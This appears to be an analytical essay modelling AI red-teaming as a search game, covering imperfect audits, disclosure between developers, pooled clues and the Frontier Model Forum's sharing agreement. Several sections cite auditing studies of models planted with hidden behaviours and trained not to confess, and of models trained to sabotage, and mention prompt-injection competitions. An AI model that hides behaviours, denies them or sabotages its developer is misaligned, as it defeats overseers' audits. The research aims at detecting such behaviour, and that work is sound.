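So far, a second search of the same place has mostly counted as waste, because Bavly and colleagues assume that a search never misses and that a discovery benefits society equally no matter how many players make it. Neither assumption fits red-teaming well, because tests miss flaws and a developer that finds a flaw usually repairs only its own model.

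### When tests miss flaws

In *Search Games with Predictions* (2024), as in much work on imperfect search, each search of the right box finds the target with probability *q*, however often someone has searched there before. If a flaw lies in a place with probability *p*, the first search finds it with probability *p* × *q*. A second search adds something only if the first one missed, so it adds

*p* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

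Suppose a flaw is in area A with probability 0.6 and in area B with probability 0.2, and each search of the right area has a 0.5 chance of finding it. If one developer searches A and another searches B, they find the flaw with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40. If both search A, they find it with probability 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45.

Doubling up is better here, even though there is a 0.15 probability that both developers find the flaw, making one find redundant. In the perfect-detection game that Nakajima studies, two searches of the right box always produce a redundant find. With these weaker tests, both searches of the right box succeed only a quarter of the time, and exactly one succeeds half of the time.

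The second search of a place is worth 1 − *q* times as much as the first. If tests work equally well everywhere, the second developer should search a different place only if it is more than 1 − *q* times as likely as the first place to contain the flaw. The same reasoning applies to larger budgets. A third search of A would add 0.075 to the probability of finding the flaw, and a second search of B would add only 0.05, so the best use of four searches is three in A and one in B, for a total probability of 0.625.

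Repeating a search therefore wastes the least effort where tests are weakest. If a test catches only a tenth of the flaws, the second search is worth 90% as much as the first, though neither is likely to find anything. A rival also learns less from a failed search when the test is weak. Even with a test that catches half the flaws, one failed search of A lowers the chance that the flaw is there only from 0.6 to 0.43, and a second lowers it to 0.27.

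The simple rule is only a starting point, because real tests are more likely to find flaws in some areas than in others, and a model can have many flaws. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) lists both unequal detection rates and multiple targets among the cases that need more work.

### How often do AI audits miss?

Researchers can measure detection rates by planting flaws in a model and asking auditors to find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of every run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model,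 and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

If every run had the same 35.5% chance of success, a second run would add 0.355 × 0.645 = 0.229, bringing the total to about 58%, as much as the best tool achieves in one run. But the chances were far from equal. By chatting, the investigator found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in only 17 of 64. A second run adds little to the first figure because there is hardly anything left to find. On average over many flaws, it adds

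(average *q*) × (1 − average *q*) − variance of *q*.

Repeating a search adds nothing if the method always finds certain flaws and never finds the others, whatever its average success rate.

Another method can add more. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, a tool that expands short instructions into long test conversations. The last two rows of this table are calculations from their results, assuming that separate runs on the same behaviour succeed or fail independently:

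| | Deference to users | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with chat alone | 27% | 94% | 60% |
| One run with Petri | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Two runs with chat alone | 46% | 99.6% | 73% |
| One run of each kind | 74% | 97% | 85% |

The two methods are about equally good on average, but the second run adds twice as much if it uses the other method as it does if it repeats the first. The contrast is especially clear for this pair of behaviours. Across all 14 behaviours, the investigator did slightly worse with Petri than without it. Still, the calculation suggests that two developers using different methods could search the same area without much waste.

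Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time. When researchers ran many investigations in parallel and combined the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the investigations had succeeded or failed independently, four would have been enough to include at least one success 43% of the time. Either the parallel investigations tended to miss in the same way, or combining the findings lost some correct answers. Anthropic does report that single investigators tended to fixate on their early hypotheses.

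Auditors do much better with flaws that a model doesn't hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Three successes leave much uncertainty, since an auditor with a 50% detection rate would catch all three one time in eight. But if the detection rate for open sabotage is as high as this result suggests, a second audit for it would be worth much less than one aimed at concealed behaviour.

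All these flaws were artificial, and Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident, so a developer's own red team could have higher or lower detection rates.

### When each developer repairs its own model

Now suppose tests never miss a flaw, but a developer that finds one repairs only its own model. The two developers' models share a flaw, which is in area A with probability 0.6 or area B with probability 0.4. Each developer can search one area, and each repaired model is worth 1. Let the *spillover rate*, *s*, be the share of a finding's value that also reaches the rival's model because the finder discloses the flaw and the rival fixes it.

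If both developers search A, both repair their models with probability 0.6, so the expected total is 1.2. If they split up, one of them always finds the flaw. The finder gains 1 and the rival gains *s*, for a total of 1 + *s*. Splitting up is better for society if *s* is more than 0.2.

A developer makes a different comparison. If its rival searches A, searching A too is worth 0.6 to the developer. Searching B is worth 0.4 from its own findings plus 0.6 × *s* from its rival's. It will search B only if 0.4 + 0.6 × *s* is at least 0.6, which means *s* must be at least 1/3.

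| Spillover rate | Social payoff if both search A | Social payoff if they split up | Value of searching B to a developer whose rival searches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 1/3 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Between 0.2 and 1/3, the developers duplicate too much work. At 0.25, for example, a developer that moved from A to B would lose 0.05, but its rival would gain 0.1 from the chance of hearing about a flaw in B. The developer doesn't count that gain, so it stays in A.

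When developers disclose nothing, duplication is the best they can do, because a 0.6 chance of repairing two models is worth more than repairing one for certain. But full disclosure could raise the value of the same two searches from 1.2 to 2.

### How disclosure encourages developers to spread out

When a rival finds a flaw, a developer already receives a fraction *s* of the value of a repair. If the developer also finds the flaw, it receives the full value, so its own find adds only 1 − *s*. In the search game, each developer therefore keeps a share *r* = 1 − *s* of the full reward when both find the same flaw.

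The spillover rate *s* helps determine whether solitary-search dominance holds, meaning that a developer prefers searching any location alone to sharing another or staying idle. With costless searches, the condition holds if no location is worth more than 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as another in the same cell. Area A is 1.5 times as likely as B to contain the flaw, so the threshold is again *s* = 1/3. If developers disclose nothing, the condition fails unless all the locations they consider possible are equally valuable. If they disclose everything and rivals can always use it, the condition holds however much the locations differ in value.

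Here two finders produce two repaired models, and a sole finder produces 1 + *s*. The proof of Theorem 1 still works if tests never miss and developers value repairs as society does. A developer that moves from one shared area to another changes society's payoff by the same amount as its own, and one that moves to an empty area benefits society at least as much as itself. As before, under solitary-search dominance, no developer leaves an area it searches alone to join a rival.

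Weak tests make developers less willing to spread out, because a rival that searches the same area often misses the flaw and has nothing to pass on. Weak tests also give society more reason to want a second search of the same area. In the example with areas A and B, if tests catch half of the flaws, splitting up is better for society only when *s* exceeds 0.5 and is an equilibrium only when *s* is at least 2/3.

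More generally, a developer whose rival is searching the likelier area will go to the other one if its relative likelihood is at least 1 − *qs*. Society would want it to go if the relative likelihood is more than 1 − 2*qs*/(1 + *s*). The table compares these break-even points:

| Spillover rate | Developer, tests never miss | Society, tests never miss | Developer, tests catch half | Society, tests catch half |
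|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With no disclosure, the developer and society both prefer the likelier area, even if a rival is there. With full disclosure, a developer that searches at all chooses the area society prefers. The developer's and society's preferences differ most when *s* is about 0.4, so a modest amount of disclosure could leave developers duplicating work that has become wasteful.

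The spillover rate *s* can be high only if a developer is willing to disclose the flaws it finds, the rival's model shares them, and the rival can repair them. Attacks in the 2026 competition carried over better from robust models to weak ones than the reverse, so *s* may be higher in that direction. The developer of a weak model could learn much from its rival's findings and have less to offer in return.

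A finding can also be useful before anyone knows how to fix the flaw. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) calculates how likely a firm should think it is that its own product is unsafe if that product passes a test but a rival's similar product turns out to be unsafe. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between them is 0.5, and the test catches half of unsafe products. The firm should then raise its estimate of the risk in its own product to 43%, which would give it reason to test the product again.

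### Waiting for a rival to find the flaw

With full disclosure, developers have a reason to search too little. Suppose *s* = 1 and one developer is searching A. The other already benefits if the flaw is there, so searching B is worth only an additional 0.4 to it. Society gains 0.8, because a find in B repairs both models. If the search costs between 0.4 and 0.8, the second developer will leave B unsearched even though the gain to society would exceed the cost.

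If each search costs 0.7, neither developer searches at all, because searching even A is worth only 0.6 to the developer that does it. Society would gain 1.2 from that search. The gap between the value to society and the value to the searcher grows with the number of developers that can use a finding. With five developers, a search of B would be worth 2 to society but still only 0.4 to the developer that ran it.

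Disclosure may nevertheless be worth having even if it reduces the amount of searching. Let each search cost 0.5 and subtract the costs from society's gain:

| | Searches | Social payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, both developers search A | 2 | 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 |
| Full disclosure, one developer searches A | 1 | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Full disclosure, developers search A and B | 2 | 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 |

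The first two rows show what self-interested developers would do. Disclosure halves the amount of searching but more than triples the social payoff. Free-riding causes the remaining social loss of 0.3 and gives each developer a reason to wait for the other, since the one that searches A nets 0.1 and the one that relies on that search gets 0.6.

Choi and colleagues find a similar temptation when firms decide how soon to release a product. Their model has two firms and two periods. Releasing a product in the first period reveals to everyone whether it is safe. A firm that waits can test its product privately and watch what happens to its rival's product. The tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they can miss an unsafe one.

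For example, suppose that the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe, and that tests catch 80% of unsafe products. Serving the whole market for one period earns 1 if the product is safe and costs 1 in liability if it is not. When both firms sell, they divide the market equally, except that a firm that released a safe product first keeps 60% of the market in the second period. The model then gives these expected profits:

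| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Firm waits | 0.160 | 0.092 |

Waiting is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both wait and expect 0.092. Each would expect 0.1 if both released early, because they would learn the truth sooner. The difference is small here, but the incentive is the same as in the search for a shared flaw, where each firm would rather learn from the other's search than run its own.

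The comparison doesn't hold for effects on the public. An early release can harm people, and Choi and colleagues show that if the possible harm is large enough and the later period doesn't count for too much more than the first, society is better off when both firms wait. In that case, free-riding on a rival's release can protect the public, but free-riding on a rival's red team has no such benefit because a test inside a company exposes nobody to the product.

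In their model, the counterpart to a second search is a second early release. The firms' joint profit is higher when both release early than when only one does, unless the products' risks are perfectly correlated or private tests are perfect. In those two cases, the second release produces no useful information and joint profit is the same. Examining two AI models should likewise reveal more than examining one if the models are only partly alike and tests are imperfect.

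### Do developers rank failures as society does?

The other condition of Theorem 1, ordinal consistency, is that a developer and society never rank two areas in opposite orders by expected value. It holds if the developer bears the same fraction of the harm in every area, even if that fraction is small. For example, a developer that bears 10% of every loss would search areas in the right order, though it might not search enough.

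The fraction probably varies a great deal. When a chatbot insults its users, the company suffers much of the damage through bad publicity and lost sales. In a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on other people, and the company can't lose more than it is worth. An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking:

| | Embarrassing failures | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a search finds a flaw | 0.3 | 0.01 |
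| Loss that a repair would save the developer | 10 | 100 |
| Loss that a repair would save society | 12 | 10,000 |
| Expected value of the search to the developer | 3 | 1 |
| Expected value of the search to society | 3.6 | 100 |

The developer would lose ten times as much from a catastrophe as from an embarrassment, but it searches for embarrassing flaws first because they are thirty times as likely to turn up. It would search for catastrophic flaws first only if it stood to lose more than 300 from a catastrophe, which is 3% of the harm to society.

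Disclosure can partly make up for this. If two such developers can each search one area, the second will leave embarrassing failures to its rival as long as a find they share is worth no more to it than a find of its own in the other area. This requires 3 × (1 − *s*) to be at most 1, so *s* must be at least 2/3. The developers then cover both areas, although neither ranks the areas as society does. If they disclosed less, or had only one search between them, nobody would look for the catastrophic flaw.

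Choi and colleagues derive a related result for a single firm deciding when to release a product. The firm's incentives match society's only if its share of the possible harm equals its share of the possible benefit. For instance, if consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should bear a third of the harm. If it bears less, it will accept risks that society would not.

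How AI developers rank these areas is hard to observe. They clearly look for catastrophic failures, as Anthropic has in its work with biosecurity experts, and a company that cared only about everyday embarrassment would have little reason to run such tests. But a company can test for a risk and still choose a different next test than society would. Choi and colleagues quote a resignation letter from February 2026 in which Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". This is one person's account, and in the quoted passage he doesn't say which tests, if any, the company neglected.

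### Can competition make developers more careful?

Competition could strengthen safety efforts if an accident at one company hurts the others. A catastrophe caused by one model might lead to strict regulation of the whole industry or a loss of public trust in it. Developers would then care about flaws in each other's models.

To see what this would change, return to the flaw in A or B, and suppose that each developer also gains *h* when its rival's model gets repaired. A developer whose rival searches A will now search B if *s* is at least

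1 / (3 + 2*h*).

When *h* is 0, the threshold is 1/3, as before. When *h* is 1, the developer cares as much about its rival's model as about its own, and the threshold falls to 0.2, the same as society's. With full disclosure, the developer would also pay up to 0.8 to search B, so the free-riding disappears too.

But *h* can be negative, because a developer may win customers when a rival's chatbot embarrasses its owner. If *h* is −0.5, the developers split up only when *s* reaches 0.5, and each has less reason to pay for a search that would help the other. So rivalry may discourage useful searches for ordinary failures and encourage useful searches for catastrophic ones.

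In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to improve their technology. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing, where they can slow down to let safety knowledge catch up.

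The outcome depends on the effective disaster rate that firms face if they race. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can be an equilibrium. Above 1, only pacing is, because a leader in a race would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

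In the middle range, both firms earn more by pacing but may still end up racing, much as searchers can settle on the worse of two equilibria. Restraint is easier when safety advances faster, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If safety advanced at 90% of racing speed instead of 50%, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

The firms in this model care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society. The model is a strong argument that rivalry need not lead to recklessness if firms consider the shared danger large, but it predicts a race if they consider it small.

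In an older model, the danger must be greater before developers become cautious. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers that imitate the most successful strategies. Suppose a large prize is within reach and ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the chance that ignoring safety leads to disaster for the developer is below 33%, all of them are better off taking the risk, and they do. Above 78%, they choose safety without any regulation. In between, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but careless developers win.

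Customers may also reward safer products. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm with a proven safe product keeps more of the market, and they suggest interpreting this advantage partly as a premium for safety. However, a firm can prove its product safe only by releasing it, so a larger premium also gives firms more reason to release early. Suppose private tests are perfect, each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the first firm to release a safe one keeps 80% of the market. With the same profits and liability as before, a firm expects to lose 0.10 by serving the market in the first period. If the products' risks are perfectly correlated, a firm that releases first gains 0.135 in later profits, so both release early. If the risks are independent, the gain falls to 0.06, and both waiting also becomes an equilibrium.

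Shared flaws make this kind of race more likely. When the products are either both safe or both unsafe, a firm with a safe product always faces a competitor later, which makes an early lead more valuable.

None of these models shows whether competition increases red-teaming. Choi and colleagues leave out spending on safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. A premium for safety would reward red-teaming more directly if customers could compare products by their test results instead of their record after release. FAR.AI's leaderboard allows this comparison for one kind of failure. A developer whose model does badly on it has a reason to find and fix flaws of that kind, even if its rivals fixed theirs long ago.

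## Does pooling private information improve the search?

A developer that discloses a flaw lets its rivals repair it. It could also help them before anyone has searched, by telling them where it expects to find flaws. *Pooling* means combining these private signals into one shared view. *Assignment* is the separate step of deciding who searches where. Developers could pool without assignment by publishing their suspicions and then each choosing its own tests. They could also divide the areas of risk among themselves without revealing any suspicions.

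Pooling can't worsen the best possible result, since searchers could ignore what they learn, but it can worsen the result when searchers are self-interested. Suppose exactly one of two families of tests, each equally likely, will reveal a flaw, and each of two developers can search one family. The finder earns a reward of 1, which the developers split if both find the flaw. Searching different families is an equilibrium, and it always finds the flaw. Now suppose both developers see a clue that points to the right family 70% of the time. Searching that family together is worth 0.7/2 = 0.35 to each developer, while searching the other one alone is worth 0.3. Both therefore follow the clue and find the flaw only 70% of the time, compared with 75% if each had chosen a family at random.

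The clue does harm because it removes the solitary-search dominance that Bavly and colleagues' theorem requires. The two families start out equal in value, but the clue makes one worth 2.3 times as much as the other, above the limit of two for an equal split. Nakajima leaves open whether sharper shared beliefs can reduce what searchers find in equilibrium, and this small example shows that they can.

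### Sixteen boxes and eight clues

In Nakajima's benchmark of sixteen equally likely boxes and eight searchers, each searcher's clue points to the right box with probability 0.20 and to each wrong box with probability 0.8/15, or about 0.053. The clues are independent, and each searcher opens one box. Nakajima compares four ways of using the clues:

| What the searchers do | Chance that a given searcher opens the right box | Average number of different boxes opened | Chance that somebody finds the target |
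|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the clues and all follow the best guess | 0.383 | 1 | 0.383 |
| Pool the clues, then compete for a prize that joint finders split | 0.344 | 2.67 | 0.599 |
| Each follow their own clue | 0.200 | 6.16 | 0.832 |
| Pool the clues and let a coordinator assign eight boxes | 0.107 | 8 | 0.859 |

The better the average searcher's choice, the worse the group does. Searchers who follow their own clues are each wrong with probability 0.8, so all eight miss with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.168. At least one succeeds with probability

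1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.832.

If the searchers pool their clues and choose the box with the most, their guess has a 0.383 chance of being right, compared with 0.20 for a single clue. But when all eight searchers act on that guess, they open only one box. At least one clue must have pointed to it, so somebody would have opened it if each searcher had followed their own clue. The group would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes, which would succeed half the time.

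The coordinator sends one searcher to each box that has a clue and any remaining searchers to boxes without a clue. These extra searches help only when all eight clues are wrong. In those cases, they find the target about 16% of the time, which adds 0.168 × 0.16 = 0.027 to the chance of success. A coordinator with only seven searchers would succeed with probability 0.836, so pooling and assignment together save about one search in eight.

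Competing searchers do worse because they all favour boxes with several clues and tend to neglect boxes with only one. The right box gets exactly one clue about a third of the time (8 × 0.2 × 0.8⁷ = 0.336), and if everyone follows their own clue, somebody always opens it.

For example, suppose that three clues point to box A, two to box B, and one each to C, D and E. A clue is 3.75 times as likely to point to the right box as to any particular wrong box, so each clue multiplies a box's relative odds by 3.75. The probability that the target is in A is then 0.592, compared with 0.158 for B, 0.042 for each of C, D and E, and 0.011 for each of the other eleven boxes.

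| What the searchers do | Boxes they open | Chance of finding the target |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the pooled best guess | A | 0.592 |
| Compete, using the same random rule | A or B | 0.715 |
| Each follow their own clue | A, B, C, D and E | 0.876 |
| Follow a coordinator | A to E and three others | 0.910 |

A competing searcher picks A with probability 0.83 and B with probability 0.17. It never opens C, because A is worth 0.592/8 = 0.074 even when shared with seven others, while C is worth only 0.042.

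### How much depends on the benchmark?

The figure of 0.599 for competing searchers assumes that they all follow the same random rule. That is one of several equilibria, all of which stay within the 2 − 1/*N* limit on the price of anarchy. In the best equilibrium for the example with boxes A to E, seven searchers choose A and one chooses B. They find the target with probability 0.750, still well below what they would achieve by following their own clues.

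The choice of equilibrium matters more when the clues disagree. If all eight clues point to different boxes, searchers using the random rule find the target with probability 0.518. If they managed to each take a different one of those boxes, they would find it with probability 0.789, and none would gain by switching boxes.

The chance of success falls even if only some searchers follow the pooled best guess. Somebody's clue already points to that box, so a searcher who switches to it adds nothing and may leave another box unopened. Nakajima calculates that the chance falls from 0.832 to 0.791 when one searcher switches, and to 0.643 when four do.

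The problem disappears when there is enough evidence. Nakajima enlarges the benchmark but keeps half as many searchers as boxes and each clue 20% accurate. The pooled best guess is right 38% of the time with 16 boxes, 95% with 64 and almost always with 256. With 256 boxes, an average of about 26 clues point to the right box and fewer than one points to a typical wrong box. Pooling also works without assignment in the three-coins example, where the combined signals identify the location exactly and raise the chance of success from 3/4 to 1.

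If clues become less accurate as boxes are added, a larger search can make the problem worse. Suppose each clue is always 3.75 times as likely to point to the right box as to any particular wrong one. With enough wrong boxes, one of them will almost certainly have more clues pointing to it than the right one does, so the best guess becomes nearly useless. Neither sharing clues nor coordinating the search achieves much alone in this case. Competing searchers who share all the clues succeed with a probability close to 0.547, and a coordinator with no clues succeeds with probability 0.5. A coordinator with all the clues succeeds with probability 0.874.

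Red-teaming probably includes both kinds of evidence. If an attack works on one developer's model, a rival can try it and soon learn whether its own model is vulnerable, so sharing the attack helps even if nobody coordinates the testing. A suspicion that flaws lie in some broad area is much weaker evidence, and publishing it might draw several red teams to that area and away from others.

### When the clues come from the same source

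Following private clues works well in the benchmark because the clues differ. Nakajima also considers a case where each searcher copies a common clue with probability *c* and otherwise gets an independent one. The common clue is as accurate as a private clue.

All eight can miss in two ways. If the common clue is wrong, each searcher succeeds only by getting an independent clue that is right, which has probability 0.2 × (1 − *c*). If the common clue is right, they all miss only when nobody copies it and every independent clue is wrong. The chance that somebody finds the target is therefore

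1 − 0.8 × [1 − 0.2(1 − *c*)]⁸ − 0.2 × [0.8(1 − *c*)]⁸.

When *c* is 0.5, this comes to 0.655, compared with 0.832 for independent clues. The other ways of using the clues suffer too, but by different amounts:

| Probability of copying | All follow the pooled best guess | Compete | Each follow their own clue | Follow a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.599 | 0.832 | 0.859 |
| 0.5 | 0.271 | 0.552 | 0.655 | 0.768 |
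| 0.7 | 0.240 | 0.477 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| 0.8 | 0.221 | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.664 |
| 0.9 | 0.206 | 0.388 | 0.319 | 0.621 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.382 | 0.200 | 0.573 |

Competing searchers succeed more often than those who follow their own clues once *c* exceeds about 0.79. At that point, the eight searchers have on average only about 2.7 independent clues between them, and both approaches succeed with probability 0.434.

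The reason is clearest when everyone copies. All eight clues then point to one box, which has a 0.2 chance of being right, and searchers who follow their clues all open it. Some competitors go elsewhere, because they know that sharing that box with seven others would be worth only 0.2/8 = 0.025, while a box no one else opens is worth 0.053. The coordinator sends one searcher to the favoured box and the other seven to separate boxes, for a total chance of 0.2 + 7 × 0.053 = 0.573.

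This comparison assumes that competitors know how common copying is and allow for it when they combine the clues. Otherwise, counting clues can mislead them. If *c* is 0.4 and the clues split six to two between two boxes, the box with two clues is about 1.2 times as likely to be right as the box with six. The six clues may all come from one wrong source, whereas the two searchers who agree on the other box are more likely to have reached it independently.

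The 0.79 threshold is specific to this benchmark. Nakajima tried 72 combinations of boxes, searchers and clue accuracy. In 52 of them, competitors overtook searchers who followed their own clues, at copying probabilities between about 0.29 and 0.98. In the other 20, they never did within the range he tested. But he proves that the coordinator's advantage over searchers who follow their own clues always grows with copying. In the main benchmark, it rises from 0.027 to 0.373, so assignment becomes much more valuable when searchers rely on the same sources.

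### Do AI developers use the same sources?

AI developers share some sources, and the evidence is clearest for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design Gray Swan's 2026 competition on these attacks (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The organisers gave all three companies the attacks that broke models with publicly available weights, so the companies hold some of the same attacks.

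OpenAI and Anthropic have since used Gray Swan's tests on new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for the same kind of attack.

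Developers also hire some of the same testers. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) says Amazon chose its outside partners partly for their "previous/parallel red teaming work with other AI model developers". One of them, ActiveFence, wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. In March 2026, VentureBeat listed the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, as testers of both Anthropic's and Google's models. Forkast reports that these two organizations also tested GPT-6 Astra.

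There is less evidence that different developers use the same AI models to attack their systems. Gray Swan advertises an automated tester called Shade and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic among its customers, but the list doesn't show which of them use Shade. VentureBeat reported in June that Anthropic had used Shade on Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI has private attackers such as GPT-Red. In one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training.

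The developers' tests have differed in other ways. VentureBeat's June comparison listed an internal Anthropic test with 129 browser environments and an internal OpenAI test of connections to other software. OpenAI has since retired its test because recent models nearly always pass it. Private tests like these give each developer some independent clues, even if it buys other tests from the same supplier as its rivals.

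Two developers could also overlook the same areas if they gave their separate AI attackers the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues point out that a red team's instructions limit which harms it can find, and that this remains true when the testers are AI agents, because people still write the instructions.

Nobody has measured how much these sources steer developers' searches. A developer's red team might search elsewhere first, with a shared benchmark run only at the end to compare the model with others. Each developer also has to test its own model, so running the same benchmark isn't necessarily wasteful, but something is lost when shared tests replace searches that only one developer would have thought of.

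Nakajima suggests estimating the amount of copying from the number of different places searchers propose. In his benchmark, eight searchers propose an average of 6.16 different boxes without copying and 1.36 when *c* is 0.95. Developers could try something similar by each listing the families of tests they would examine first. But they might all list biological weapons because the danger is obvious, so agreement alone wouldn't show that they had copied a common source.

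### Who would reveal what they know?

Competing searchers may not want to pool their signals. If a pirate shows a treasure map to a rival, the rival may use it to reach the treasure first. In Chen and colleagues' treasure hunt, the pirates avoid this problem by signing a binding contract before they reveal anything, and each agrees to dig only where the captain assigns.

To divide the places that appear on every map, the captain simulates a race in which each pirate digs at the places on their own map in random order. The captain then assigns each place to a pirate at random, with each pirate's probability equal to their chance of winning the race. A pirate with a more precise map therefore gets more places on average, and has the same chance of finding the treasure as in the simulation.

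Chen and colleagues prove that a pirate can't improve its chances by lying if the others tell the truth. Adding false places to its map makes the map look less precise, so the pirate's share shrinks. Leaving out a real place makes the map look more precise, but if the treasure is there, nobody may dig for it. A pirate who hides one of ten places might increase its share by a factor of 10/9, but the chance that the treasure is among the places assigned falls to 9/10, which cancels the gain.

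The contract can greatly reduce the number of digs. If two pirates have maps with 300 places each and only 30 in common, the average falls from about 200 to about 16. A pirate may still prefer to stay out when the others sign, but the possible gain is small. Staying out gains nothing with two pirates, and with five it adds at most 0.0003 to a pirate's chance of winning if each of the other maps has at least 100 places.

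All this depends on somebody enforcing the contract. Chen and colleagues joke that a captain could behead pirates who dig elsewhere, but they don't explain how enforcement would work.

Without a contract, as in the games of Bavly and colleagues, searchers have no such protection, but they might still trade information if each gets something useful in return. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (2018) considers players who each know a range that contains a gold mine. If one player's range lies entirely inside another's, the better-informed player learns nothing from an exchange but gives its rival valuable information. The paper shows that some players of this kind can trade truthfully under rules that make the exchange equally useful to both sides. But such rules are little help when one side knows much more than the other, as may happen when one developer's model is far more robust than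 its rival's.

Sharing can also discourage searchers from gathering information. Rochlin and Sarne (2015) show in *Constraining Information Sharing to Improve Cooperative Information Gathering* that limiting sharing can leave every participant better off, because each then gathers information more effectively.

AI developers may be more willing than pirates to reveal their suspicions, since a developer that mainly wants to repair its own model loses little if a rival finds the same flaw first. But the pirates' contract would suit developers badly because it assumes that every map includes the treasure, whereas a red team's information can be wrong. If one developer wrongly ruled out an area, the contract would stop all of them from searching there.

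A contract between developers would instead have to let each one test its own model anywhere, while requiring it to search its assigned areas and report what it found. That could be harder to enforce than a ban on digging, because a developer that had done little testing could submit the same report as one that had tested thoroughly and found nothing.

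## What do developers share now, and what stops them sharing more?

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to exchange certain findings. AI developers have announced no contract that divides testing among them, and this agreement is the closest thing they have.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

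The Forum had already tried something simpler. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats to its models, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies, as it explained in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement created a confidential channel for three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
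- **Threats**, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and who might be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including planning red-teaming exercises, improving safeguards and creating training data to close a known safety gap. So a company that hears about a rival's jailbreak may repair its own model and change where it searches next.

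In February 2026, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. The May brief credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but does not describe them.

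The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 did worst on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so the company could learn a great deal from its rivals' findings, but it is outside the agreement.

The Forum has not published how many findings its members exchange, how quickly they exchange them, or whether some members contribute much more than others. It also hasn't said whether members share failed searches or plans for future ones. A test that found nothing doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

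Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate the spillover rate *s*, the share of a finding's value that reaches a rival's model. An invented case shows why both volume and speed matter. Suppose a developer passes on 60% of the flaws it finds, 70% of those also exist in the rival's model, and the rival can repair 80% of the ones it has. If all the flaws are equally important, then

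*s* = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336.

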